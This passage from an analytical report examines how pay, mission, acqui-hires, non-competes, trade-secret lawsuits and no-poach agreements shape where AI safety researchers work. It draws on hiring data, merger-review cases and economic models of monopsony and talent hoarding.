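| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

The figures for hires per departure are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's figure was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Neither dataset separates safety researchers from everyone else. SignalFire's flow ratios cover engineers, and its retention rates cover all employees. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn profile.

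The flow ratios may also partly reflect company size. SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for the number of engineers at each company. If it only counted moves, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, OpenAI would lose three engineers to Anthropic for every one it gained from there, even if engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch.

Growth similarly affects the number of hires per departure, since a fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses. We can roughly correct for this. If Anthropic starts a year with 100 researchers, adds 152, and hires 22 for each one who leaves, about seven must have left. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. These numbers are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but the gap is too large for growth alone to explain, so Anthropic does seem to lose fewer people.

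It is less clear that this bidding increases concentration. Competition weakened DeepMind's dominance in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of research and advanced engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most. But 60% of the people who left DeepMind worldwide in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most stayed within a small group of rich companies.

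Competing this way takes a lot of staff. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2% of employees at six AI companies, according to SignalFire. Olson estimated that safety staff made up about 3.4% of employees at four of those companies. Human resources and recruiting staff may therefore outnumber safety staff by more than two to one.

### Whether higher pay creates more safety researchers

Higher pay could bring new people into safety research, or it could just move existing researchers between employers. The outcome depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job divided by the percentage change in its pay. If every employer raised pay by 20%, the 620 full-time equivalents on the 2025 list would grow by 4%, or about 25 people, at an elasticity of 0.2, and by 30%, or 186 people, at an elasticity of 1.5. Both elasticities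 are invented for illustration, but the lower one is more plausible over a year or two because anyone the money attracts still has to learn the work.

Suppose that only one company, with 40 safety researchers, raises its pay by 20%. Changing employer is easier than changing profession, so the supply of researchers to a single company is more elastic than the supply to the whole field. If the company's elasticity is 3, it gains 24 people. Average pay across the field rises by only about 2%, which brings in two or three newcomers if the field's elasticity is 0.2. The other 21 or 22 people have to come from other safety employers. The field hardly grows, but the company's share of it rises from 6% to 10%.

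This raises the frontier companies' combined share only when the recruits come from outside those companies. Most of the experienced Anthropic researchers on the METR recruiter's list had come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their moves made Anthropic bigger without changing the three companies' total. Those who came from universities and nonprofits increased that total.

More money would do little to ease the shortage of senior researchers in the short run. Fellowship programmes already produce plenty of beginners, but beginners need years of supervised work, and the people qualified to supervise them are the senior researchers the companies are bidding for.

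Bidding can also shrink the field. Many safety researchers know how to train and test large models, which is what capabilities teams need. Suppose capabilities pay rises by 50% while safety pay stays the same, and every 10 percentage points of that rise draws away 2% of safety researchers. The field would lose 62 people, more than twice as many as it gained from the general 20% raise at the lower elasticity. Existing headcounts don't track individuals, so they can't show how often researchers make this move. The highest bids of 2025 and 2026 went to capabilities work. Axios cites a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build its own successors.

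### Mission as a rival explanation

Safety researchers might gather at one company even if every employer paid the same. Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI because they thought it was scaling its technology without enough safeguards. Jan Leike followed in 2024, after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. People who move for such reasons make the new employer more attractive to others who share their concerns, and a nonprofit can't recruit them just by raising salaries.

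*Mission as Management*, a blog post about Anthropic's culture, describes a similar effect from the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. OpenAI's robotics lead resigned over OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, and a senior OpenAI researcher announced a move to Anthropic. These are only two people, but both decisions came soon after a public disagreement about principles, and pay doesn't obviously explain either decision.

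A sense of mission can also lead people to leave the leading companies. According to the Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because they feared that the company and its rivals were racing to build something they might not be able to control. The AI Security Institute's staff are further evidence that people concerned about safety do not always join a frontier company.

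Anthropic's high retention is weaker evidence than it appears that employees stay for the mission. Amodei said that employees were staying despite Meta's offers, but SignalFire's 80% retention figure cannot confirm this because SignalFire published it in May 2025, before Meta's summer campaign. The figure also covers only people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki's figure does cover 2025, but by then Anthropic's employees also had valuable shares to lose, so some may have stayed for the listing rather than the mission.

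Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money instead of the mission. Anthropic's listing, completed in November 2026 according to 凤凰网, may help to separate the two motives. Departures should rise as employees become free to sell their shares and their remaining grants vest if the shares were the main thing keeping them there, but most should stay if the mission matters more.

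## Acquisitions and licensing deals made to hire a team

A company can hire a whole team in one deal, either by buying the startup that employs them (an acqui-hire) or by recruiting the staff directly and paying the startup for a licence to its technology. US officials call the second a "reverse acquihire", and it leaves the startup in existence but without most of the people who built it. Either kind of deal could concentrate safety researchers much faster than individual offers, but so far the big deals have mainly moved people who build AI products and chips.

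### How an acqui-hire works

In an acquisition, the buyer pays the startup's shareholders, mainly founders and investors, and takes over the whole company, including its code, contracts and debts. The staff become the buyer's employees. Their new employment contracts typically include shares that vest over three to four years and restrictions such as non-competes (Kim, 2020, *Organizational Mismatch*).

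The buyer may have no use for the product. For example, Facebook bought Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service, in 2010, then promptly shut it down and gave its chief executive a new job (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023, *Startup Acquisitions*).

Most acqui-hires used to be small. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) cites a count of 98 technology deals from 2009 to 2013. The average deal brought in about six workers, and most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million.

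Kim suggests two reasons for buying a team instead of recruiting its members separately. People who have worked together for years may achieve more as a group than they would apart, and an outsider often can't tell which of them did the important work.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was a two-year-old startup that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who became chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the five parts of the deal:

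- Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's employees.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could still license the same technology to others.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the conditions on it.
- It agreed to lend some of the departed staff back to Inflection for a time, to provide technical support.

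The published decision leaves out the sums. American Action Forum, a US policy group, puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million, and reports that Inflection used the money to pay its investors. The investors were therefore paid much as they would have been in a sale, and the employees got new jobs and pay packages from Microsoft.

Inflection kept its technology, its name and its chatbot, Pi. It appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Five months later it announced a cap on free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its computing resources. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in buying the company outright, because it already had a chatbot and didn't need Pi or its users.

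Other deals differed in how many staff moved and whether the buyer took shares. Google's 2024 agreement with Character.AI also combined hiring with a non-exclusive licence. Noam Shazeer returned to Google, but most of Character.AI's employees stayed. At Adept, a startup valued at over $1 billion, the founders and about 66% of the staff left for Amazon. In 2025, Meta bought 49% of the shares in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

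### How merger authorities have treated these deals

In the United States, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a merger above a certain size. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Microsoft paid Inflection several times that, but the rules apply to purchases of shares or assets, and Microsoft bought no shares. Companies can argue that hiring people is not a purchase of assets, and that a non-exclusive licence isn't either, because the startup still owns the technology. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports officials' concerns that companies may be choosing this structure to avoid notification and may be using it to weaken a young competitor without formally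 buying it.

In the UK, Microsoft similarly told the CMA that it had acquired only "bare assets" of the kind any employer can find on the open market. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed. UK merger law covers "enterprises", which it defines by their business activities, regardless of which legal entity carries them out. The CMA reasoned that AI products go out of date so quickly that the development team is the core of the business, and that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if nothing else is transferred. Microsoft had obtained a group with its own projects, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring people who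 had not worked together.

But the CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots, rivals could easily copy Pi's features, and potential business customers saw nothing in Inflection's model that made it more attractive than the alternatives.

US officials have been more vocal about these deals since the start of 2026. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in January that the agency could examine talent deals even when nobody had filed a notification. Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* that a senior FTC lawyer argued in March that the deals clearly involve acquiring assets. In their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued later that month, the FTC and the Justice Department asked whether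 the current rules capture deals that combine licences with hiring and leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". NetChoice (2026), a technology industry association, replied that the agencies have no authority to widen the set of reportable deals through mere "clarifications".

In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. The agency had become better at finding out about deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo. Ferguson was less worried that companies were buying AI rivals to shut them down. He thought the market for language models was very competitive and that buyers were more likely to want the technology for their own products.

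In one of the larger deals, the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired its founder. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that officials were looking into whether Nvidia had tried to avoid review. According to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, Nvidia responded that the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq continues to operate independently.

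These reviews mostly concern competition between products. A frontier company could buy a startup that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models without removing any competing product, so reviewers would probably find little wrong. Two economic models suggest that such a purchase could still do harm.

### Buying a team to hold down its pay

Bar-Isaac and colleagues argue that paying a startup's investors can be worthwhile even for a buyer who only wants the staff, because it removes the startup as a rival bidder for its own employees and so gives the buyer monopsony power.

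Their basic model has one startup, one employee the startup depends on, and one large company that might acquire it. The employee produces work worth vₛ at the startup or vₐ at the large company. Working at the startup also gives the employee a private benefit worth b, such as belief in its mission. Neither employer can pay less than a minimum wage w. The large company can try to hire the employee directly, and then both employers make offers at the same time. Or it can bid for the startup first and, if it succeeds, set the wage without a competing offer.

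Hiring an employee directly costs the large company more than buying the startup. The startup will pay up to vₛ to keep the employee, who also wants compensation for losing the private benefit, b, so the company has to offer vₛ + b. If it buys the startup instead, the owners will accept vₛ − w, the profit they would make by refusing. The company then pays the employee only w, for a total of vₛ. It saves b because it doesn't compensate the employee for the lost benefit.

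Suppose the employee's work is worth $10 million at the startup and $12 million at the large company, the private benefit of working at the startup is worth $3 million, and the minimum wage is $2 million. Direct hiring would fail because the company would have to offer $13 million for work worth $12 million. The startup would keep the employee by paying $9 million, which, with the private benefit, would give the employee $12 million in total. But the company can buy the startup for $8 million and pay the employee $2 million, for a profit of $2 million. The employee then gets $2 million, less than the $5 million they would have had without the large company's interest.

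The purchase is also wasteful. At the startup, the employee's work and private benefit were worth $13 million together, and at the large company the work is worth $12 million. This happens whenever

vₛ < vₐ < vₛ + b

In a more general version of the model, an acqui-hire can be wasteful even if the employee gets no private benefit from the startup. The large company can threaten to poach the employee if the owners refuse to sell, and that threat lowers the price.

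Safety researchers who chose a small organisation for its mission probably get a large private benefit from working there, so they could lose a lot if it is bought. However, the model assumes that very few employers can make full use of the employee. A well-known AI researcher in 2026 can usually get an offer from another frontier company, which the buyer has to match to keep them, so the buyer saves much less. The model is more realistic for researchers whose speciality only one or two companies want.

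It also fits an acqui-hire better than a licence-and-hire deal. Inflection's employees could turn Microsoft down, so Microsoft had to offer terms they would accept. Still, a startup that has agreed to let its core team leave is unlikely to offer much to keep the last few members.

### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

A company may also buy a team it can't use well. In the model by Benkert and colleagues, two equal companies compete in one market and a startup operates in an unrelated one, so neither company has reason to fear the startup as a future competitor. Each company may be a good or a poor match for the startup's staff, and only that company knows which. The first company can bid before the second. The combined profits of buyer and startup rise if the buyer is a good match and fall if it is a poor one. The rival loses most when the buyer is a good match.

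As an invented example, suppose two companies each make $100 million in profit and a startup makes $10 million. If the buyer were a good match for the startup, it would make $120 million before the purchase price, and the other company's profit would fall to $80 million. If the buyer were a poor match, it would make $105 million and the other company $95 million.

The first company is a poor match for the startup and earns $100 million now. If it buys the startup for $10 million, it ends up with $95 million. If it doesn't buy and the second company is a good match, the second company will buy the startup and the first will be left with $80 million. If the second company is not a good match, the first keeps its $100 million. At a 50% chance of a good match, not buying is worth $90 million on average, so the first company buys. It would buy at any chance above 25%. The staff are then less productive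 than they would have been at the startup or at the rival.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It is harder to correct than technology hoarding, because a company that buys a patent to keep it from a rival can later license it to that rival at a profit, but it can't license its employees. The model also predicts that companies hire more acquired staff in good times and, under some conditions, lay off more people in recessions.

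Hoarding is most likely when a few companies compete and one is dominant. It becomes less likely when there are many competitors, when the startup can bargain hard, or when all the buyers bid at once. Few companies compete in frontier AI, but they generally know about each other's acquisition targets. A famous team would attract several bids immediately, so this model of hoarding applies better to a small safety startup that only one company has noticed.

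It also implies that a ban on acqui-hires would help consumers most when good matches between teams and buyers are neither rare nor common. Companies have little to fear from rivals when good matches are rare, so they don't hoard staff, while most purchases put staff to better use when good matches are common. Regulators will find it hard to tell which situation they face if they can't see how well a team fits its buyer.

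### Whether acquired teams stay together

Acquiring a company concentrates researchers for long only if they stay. Kim used US census records to compare ordinary recruits with employees of high-tech startups that were less than ten years old and were bought between 1990 and 2011. The main analysis left out the startups' founders. Kim matched each acquired worker with similar recruits who joined the same buyer in the same year, then checked who was still there one, two and three years later. The matching removes two obvious explanations for a difference in retention, because both groups were new to the same employer and had similar backgrounds.

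Somers reported in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that, in an early version of Kim's study, 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits. Bar-Isaac and colleagues describe a later version in which the gap appeared only after a couple of years and ordinary recruits were 15% more likely to remain after three. The size and timing of the gap are therefore unclear, but the published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), still finds significantly higher turnover among acquired workers.

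*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found a similar pattern in two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies, using more than 30 million résumés. Acquired employees stayed for 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for matched recruits, according to a summary by Bar-Isaac and colleagues.

Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often than ordinary recruits because most of them had no say in the sale, whereas recruits chose their new employer. In the 2020 draft, acquired workers were more likely to leave when the buyer was very different from the startup, but such differences didn't affect whether ordinary recruits left. High earners also left at a higher rate than low earners. Both findings suggest that a frontier company would have trouble keeping senior safety researchers who had deliberately avoided working for one. In the published version, the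 gap between acquired workers and ordinary recruits was smaller for longtime startup employees, for teams whose founders stayed, and for startups that the buyer ran as separate units.

Inflection's staff chose to move with their founders, so they may well have stayed longer than the acquired workers Kim studied. But founders also leave, as Shazeer did when he moved to OpenAI.

Where departing researchers go matters as much as how many leave. If a frontier company bought a team of 20 safety researchers and a third of them then left for nonprofits or universities, the gain in the frontier companies' share of the 2025 list would shrink from about three percentage points to two. If those who left joined another frontier company, the gain would stay the same.

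Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that being acquired substantially increases the rate at which employees start their own companies, perhaps because the new owner neglects their ideas. For example, after the drug company Lilly bought the biotech startup Hybritech, former employees helped to build several companies that competed with Lilly, and San Diego became a centre for biotechnology, according to Recruiting News Network. An acquisition can thus spread a team out again, although this may take years.

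### The safety startups that companies have bought

Inflection and Character.AI made chatbots, Adept built AI agents, Scale AI supplied training data and Groq designed chips. Their staff may have included a few safety researchers, but the buyers wanted the teams to work on products, capabilities or hardware.

Companies have also bought startups that test or protect AI systems. The four deals below are examples, and there have been many similar ones in the security industry.

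| Startup and its work | Buyer | Staff who moved | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo: tools for finding weaknesses in AI applications | OpenAI, announced 2026 | Whole company | OpenAI said it would keep serving them and maintain the open-source version |
| Humanloop: tools for evaluating and managing AI applications | Anthropic, 2025 | Three founders and about a dozen others | Lost the service when it closed |
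| Lakera: protection against attacks on AI applications | Check Point, 2025 | Whole company | Became customers of a larger security company |
| Robust Intelligence: model testing and protection | Cisco, 2024 | Whole company | Became customers of a larger security company |

OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, while Check Point and Cisco sell security products. The security companies' purchases therefore moved people from startups to larger companies without adding anyone to a frontier company's safety staff. These purchases may also help keep safety tools independent, because a security vendor has a commercial reason to test every developer's models.

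Anthropic, a frontier company, hired Humanloop's staff without buying its technology. The staff had mostly helped businesses build reliable AI products, which is not closely related to alignment research. Even if all 15 or so counted as safety researchers, adding them to the 2025 list would raise the frontier companies' share only from about 14% to 16%. Adding Promptfoo's staff would raise it further, but they too served businesses, specialising in security testing.

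Anthropic has gained more experienced safety researchers from individual moves than from the Humanloop deal. None of the 30 people on the METR recruiter's list had joined Anthropic because it bought their employer. So there is little evidence so far that buying teams has concentrated safety researchers.

One reason is that much of the field works at universities, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which have no shareholders who could accept an offer. A frontier company could still hire most of a nonprofit's researchers at once and give the organisation some money to continue, much as Microsoft did with Inflection. Merger authorities might not object, since a nonprofit that tests AI models doesn't compete with the companies that sell them.

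## Contracts and lawsuits that restrict moves

Researchers who join a company, individually or as part of an acquired team, usually sign contracts that limit what they can do when they leave. Some terms restrict their next job, some restrict what information they can share or use, and some stop them from criticising the company. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce non-competes, the best-known of these terms, while the United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind, enforces them within limits.

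### What each instrument restricts

| Instrument | What it restricts | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | The person, who can't join a rival for a set time after leaving | Void, with an exception for owners who sell a business | Enforceable if no wider than reasonably necessary |
| Long paid notice ("garden leave") | The person, who stays on the payroll but away from work | Rare, since most employees can leave at once | Common and generally enforceable |
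| Vesting schedule | The person, by making an early exit expensive | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Confidentiality term | Information | Enforceable, unless it is so broad that it works as a non-compete | Enforceable, but not against general skill and knowledge |
| Non-disparagement term | Criticism | Enforceable, with exceptions for reporting unlawful conduct | Enforceable, with exceptions for whistleblowing |
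| Trade-secret claim | Information, including its use by the new employer | Available under state and federal law | Available under regulations from 2018 and older case law |

Garden leave and a non-compete can keep a researcher out of work for equally long, but an employee on garden leave still draws a salary. As the accountancy firm Deloitte points out, a UK employer has no duty to pay someone who is sitting out a non-compete, although some choose to.

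A researcher who leaves a company forfeits their unvested shares wherever they go next, but a university is much less able than a competitor to make up the loss.

In 2023 the UK government proposed capping non-competes at three months. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the cap would not have applied to paid notice periods or to non-competes written into share plans, so a company willing to pay could still have kept departing staff from joining competitors for longer. The cap never became law. The government has since reopened the question and is considering a wider set of options. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, advises employers to check that any non-compete longer than six months is still defensible.

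In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule banning nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The agency can still challenge individual non-competes, but whether one is enforceable depends mainly on state law.

### Google DeepMind's non-competes

Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-competes for some of its UK staff. They often last six months for researchers without management duties who work on Gemini, and can last a year for senior researchers, according to TechSpot's summary of reporting by Business Insider. Researchers reportedly keep their normal salaries during that time. Google said it uses non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

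Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft AI, brought the terms to public attention in 2025. He wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes, and he advised people not to sign such contracts, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Microsoft was competing for the same people, so his complaint was not neutral, but former DeepMind employees described the terms in much the same way.

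One former employee told Business Insider that the year's wait is "forever in AI." An English court might not uphold a full year, because the employer would have to justify the length. But the clause can keep a researcher from moving even without a court ruling, because a researcher who ignores it risks an injunction, and a company that needs someone now may hire another candidate.

These terms have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind, which now makes far fewer hires per departure than it did in 2023. But that ratio covers staff worldwide, so it can't show how many more UK researchers would have left without a non-compete, or how much sooner.

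### How non-competes affect mobility

The best evidence comes from Michigan, which had banned non-competes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that, apparently by accident, repealed the ban along with some older statutes, which allowed employers to enforce these contracts. Because the change had nothing to do with how often inventors were switching jobs, it works as a natural experiment.

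*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. It compared how mobility changed after 1985 in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes, adjusting for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The fall was larger among inventors with skills specific to their employer and among those in narrow technical fields.

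Many alignment researchers are also narrow specialists, so the average may understate the effect on them. But patents show a move only when an inventor files at both the old and the new employer, and many AI researchers never file a patent. Few Michigan engineers in the 1980s had several rich companies bidding for them at once, as some AI researchers do.

In *Regional Disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the same accidental change to Michigan law to study whether inventors left the state. After the change, Michigan's inventors became more likely to move to states where non-competes remained unenforceable, and the effect was strongest for those whose patents had the most influence and who collaborated most. Enforcing non-competes may therefore lead a state to lose some of its best inventors, even if it keeps more of its average ones. The UK could face a similar problem with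 California, although moving to San Francisco from London, unlike from Detroit, requires a visa.

A researcher who moves to California may still be bound by a non-compete in a British contract. A state law in force since 2024 voids non-competes wherever the worker signed them, but the former employer could still sue in London, and it is unclear how much the Californian law would protect the researcher in that case.

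*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested the popular belief that Silicon Valley's engineers change jobs unusually often. It used a monthly government survey to track college-educated men in the computer industry. Living in Silicon Valley raised their chance of changing employer by 0.8 percentage points a month, about 40% of the average rate for the sample. If the average is 2% a month, that would raise the share of workers who change employer in a year from about 22% to about 29%.

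Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law affects how often they change jobs. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, even though the same law covered them. The ban on non-competes seems to increase mobility mainly where employers are already keen to hire from each other, as AI companies are. This evidence is weaker than that of the Michigan studies, because California differs from other states in many ways besides its employment law.

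### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI can't enforce a non-compete in California, but until 2024 it had a strong way to keep former employees from criticizing it. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging it or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

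These terms did not keep researchers or their know-how from competitors. Someone who signed could join Anthropic the next week and use everything they had learned except confidential information, but could not publicly say they had left because they thought OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the report that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, keeping it only where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

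In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to enforce any agreement that prevented criticism over risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

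California has since closed part of that gap. A state law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law does not give those employees a general right to tell the press or their next employer.

### Trade-secret suits

A company that can't stop an employee from leaving can still sue if the employee takes trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) explains that an owner who wins can get an injunction, damages or royalties, and extra damages if the conduct was wilful and malicious. A judge can't use the act to ban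 someone from taking a job, or put conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is the largest current test of these rules. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that two of them, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, used its secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. It also alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations.

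Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* that neither hiring 400 people from a competitor nor "coaching" them on how to leave is itself unlawful in California. He told Reuters that OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records quickly and said an injunction for Apple was "highly likely". Apple says the court has since ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential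 information. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) describes two of its main complaints. OpenAI alleges that Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, so that it can accuse almost anyone of theft. OpenAI calls this "a trap". It also says that Apple rehired a former employee who left OpenAI after six months with secrets about OpenAI's devices. Apple calls the counterclaims a distraction and said in October that its own search had found no confidential OpenAI information.

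Rivos, a chip startup, made a similar argument in a countersuit after Apple sued it in 2022. Rivos said Apple's standard intellectual property agreement was so broad that it illegally restricted employees' mobility (Fortune, 2023). The companies settled in 2024, so no court decided whether the agreement amounted to a non-compete. A court may decide that question in OpenAI's case if the parties don't settle.

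xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less success than Apple has had so far. It accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets by hiring its staff, including an engineer named Xuechen Li. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin did not let it try again. Only a successful appeal could revive the case.

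The xAI ruling makes it risky to sue a competitor only for hiring someone who may have taken files, because the suing company must also plausibly allege that the competitor knowingly obtained or used them. Individual researchers have less protection, because a former employer can sue them over the files even if the new employer never saw them.

### Capabilities knowledge and safety knowledge

Trade-secret law should hold back capabilities knowledge more than safety knowledge. It can protect a cheaper training method that a company keeps secret and competitors would value, but a researcher can take a published method for detecting deception to any employer. None of the lawsuits above is about safety research.

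Non-competes and garden leave cover both kinds of researcher, but the delay may matter more for capabilities. Suppose that what a researcher knows loses half its value to a new employer every h years. After a wait of t years, the share of its value left is:

share left = 2^(−t/h)

As an invented example, if capabilities knowledge has a half-life of six months and safety knowledge one of three years, then after a year's wait the first keeps 25% of its value and the second 79%. Skill at designing tests for deception may well outlast any one model, but knowledge of how a particular model fails probably goes out of date as fast as that model's training recipe.

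Del些 also uses up researchers' time, which is scarce in the safety field. If 20 safety researchers each waited six months, the field would lose ten person-years of work, or 1.6% of the annual output of the 620 full-time equivalents on the 2025 list. If a non-compete covers only rival companies, some of them might instead join a university or the AI Security Institute, where they could start sooner.

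Confidentiality terms restrict the spread of safety knowledge more. They can cover anything a company hasn't published, whether or not it has commercial value, including the details of an incident, a test that a model failed, or a safety method that looked promising but didn't work. A competitor might pay little for such information but could use it to avoid repeating the mistake. A researcher who changes employer can use the general lesson, and will probably design better tests because of it, but can't share the results that would convince new colleagues.

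Non-disparagement terms affect safety researchers more than other employees, since their criticisms are more likely to concern risks to the public. OpenAI's change of policy removed the best-known example, but its employees, like those of other companies, still have confidentiality obligations, so a former employee may be free to call the company reckless but unable to disclose the evidence.

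## No-poach agreements and competition law

Employers can also restrict moves by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Researchers can read a non-compete before signing it, but they may never find out about a no-poach agreement between employers. Several of Silicon Valley's largest companies had such agreements covering their engineers in the 2000s. Court papers from the resulting cases show in unusual detail how the agreements worked, and they are still a good guide to which kinds of cooperation over staff the law would allow AI companies.

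### What the companies agreed

In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five agreements, each between two of them. That December it sued the film company Lucasfilm over a sixth. The department's court papers in *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010) describe promises not to "cold call", meaning to approach another company's employee who has not applied for a job. An Apple engineer could still apply to Google, but Google had promised not to contact them first.

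Cold calls mattered because many of the best candidates weren't looking for a job. Several of the companies received a huge number of applications each year but still had to cold call engineers at other firms to fill certain posts.

| Companies | In force by | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | January 2005 | No cold calls, notice of any offer to the other's staff, and no improving on a first offer |
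| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | No cold calls by Google to Intuit's staff |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | No cold calls |

The Lucasfilm and Pixar pact, which the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes, went furthest of the six. An animator at one studio who got an offer from the other could not start a bidding war, because the studio making the offer had promised not to raise it. None of the pacts had an end date or was limited to particular jobs or places.

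No-poach agreements may have been much more widespread. Posner and Zheng (2025), in *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy*, count more than forty technology firms that, over three decades, agreed not to poach one another's employees.

### How the companies enforced the pacts

Apple kept a "Do Not Call List" for its recruiters, and Google's hiring manual had a similar list that included Apple, Intel and Intuit. When a recruiter ignored these lists, chief executives dealt with it personally. In 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs forwarded Google's Eric Schmidt a message that a Google recruiter had sent to an Apple employee. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs passed the news on to Apple's human resources department with only a smiley face.

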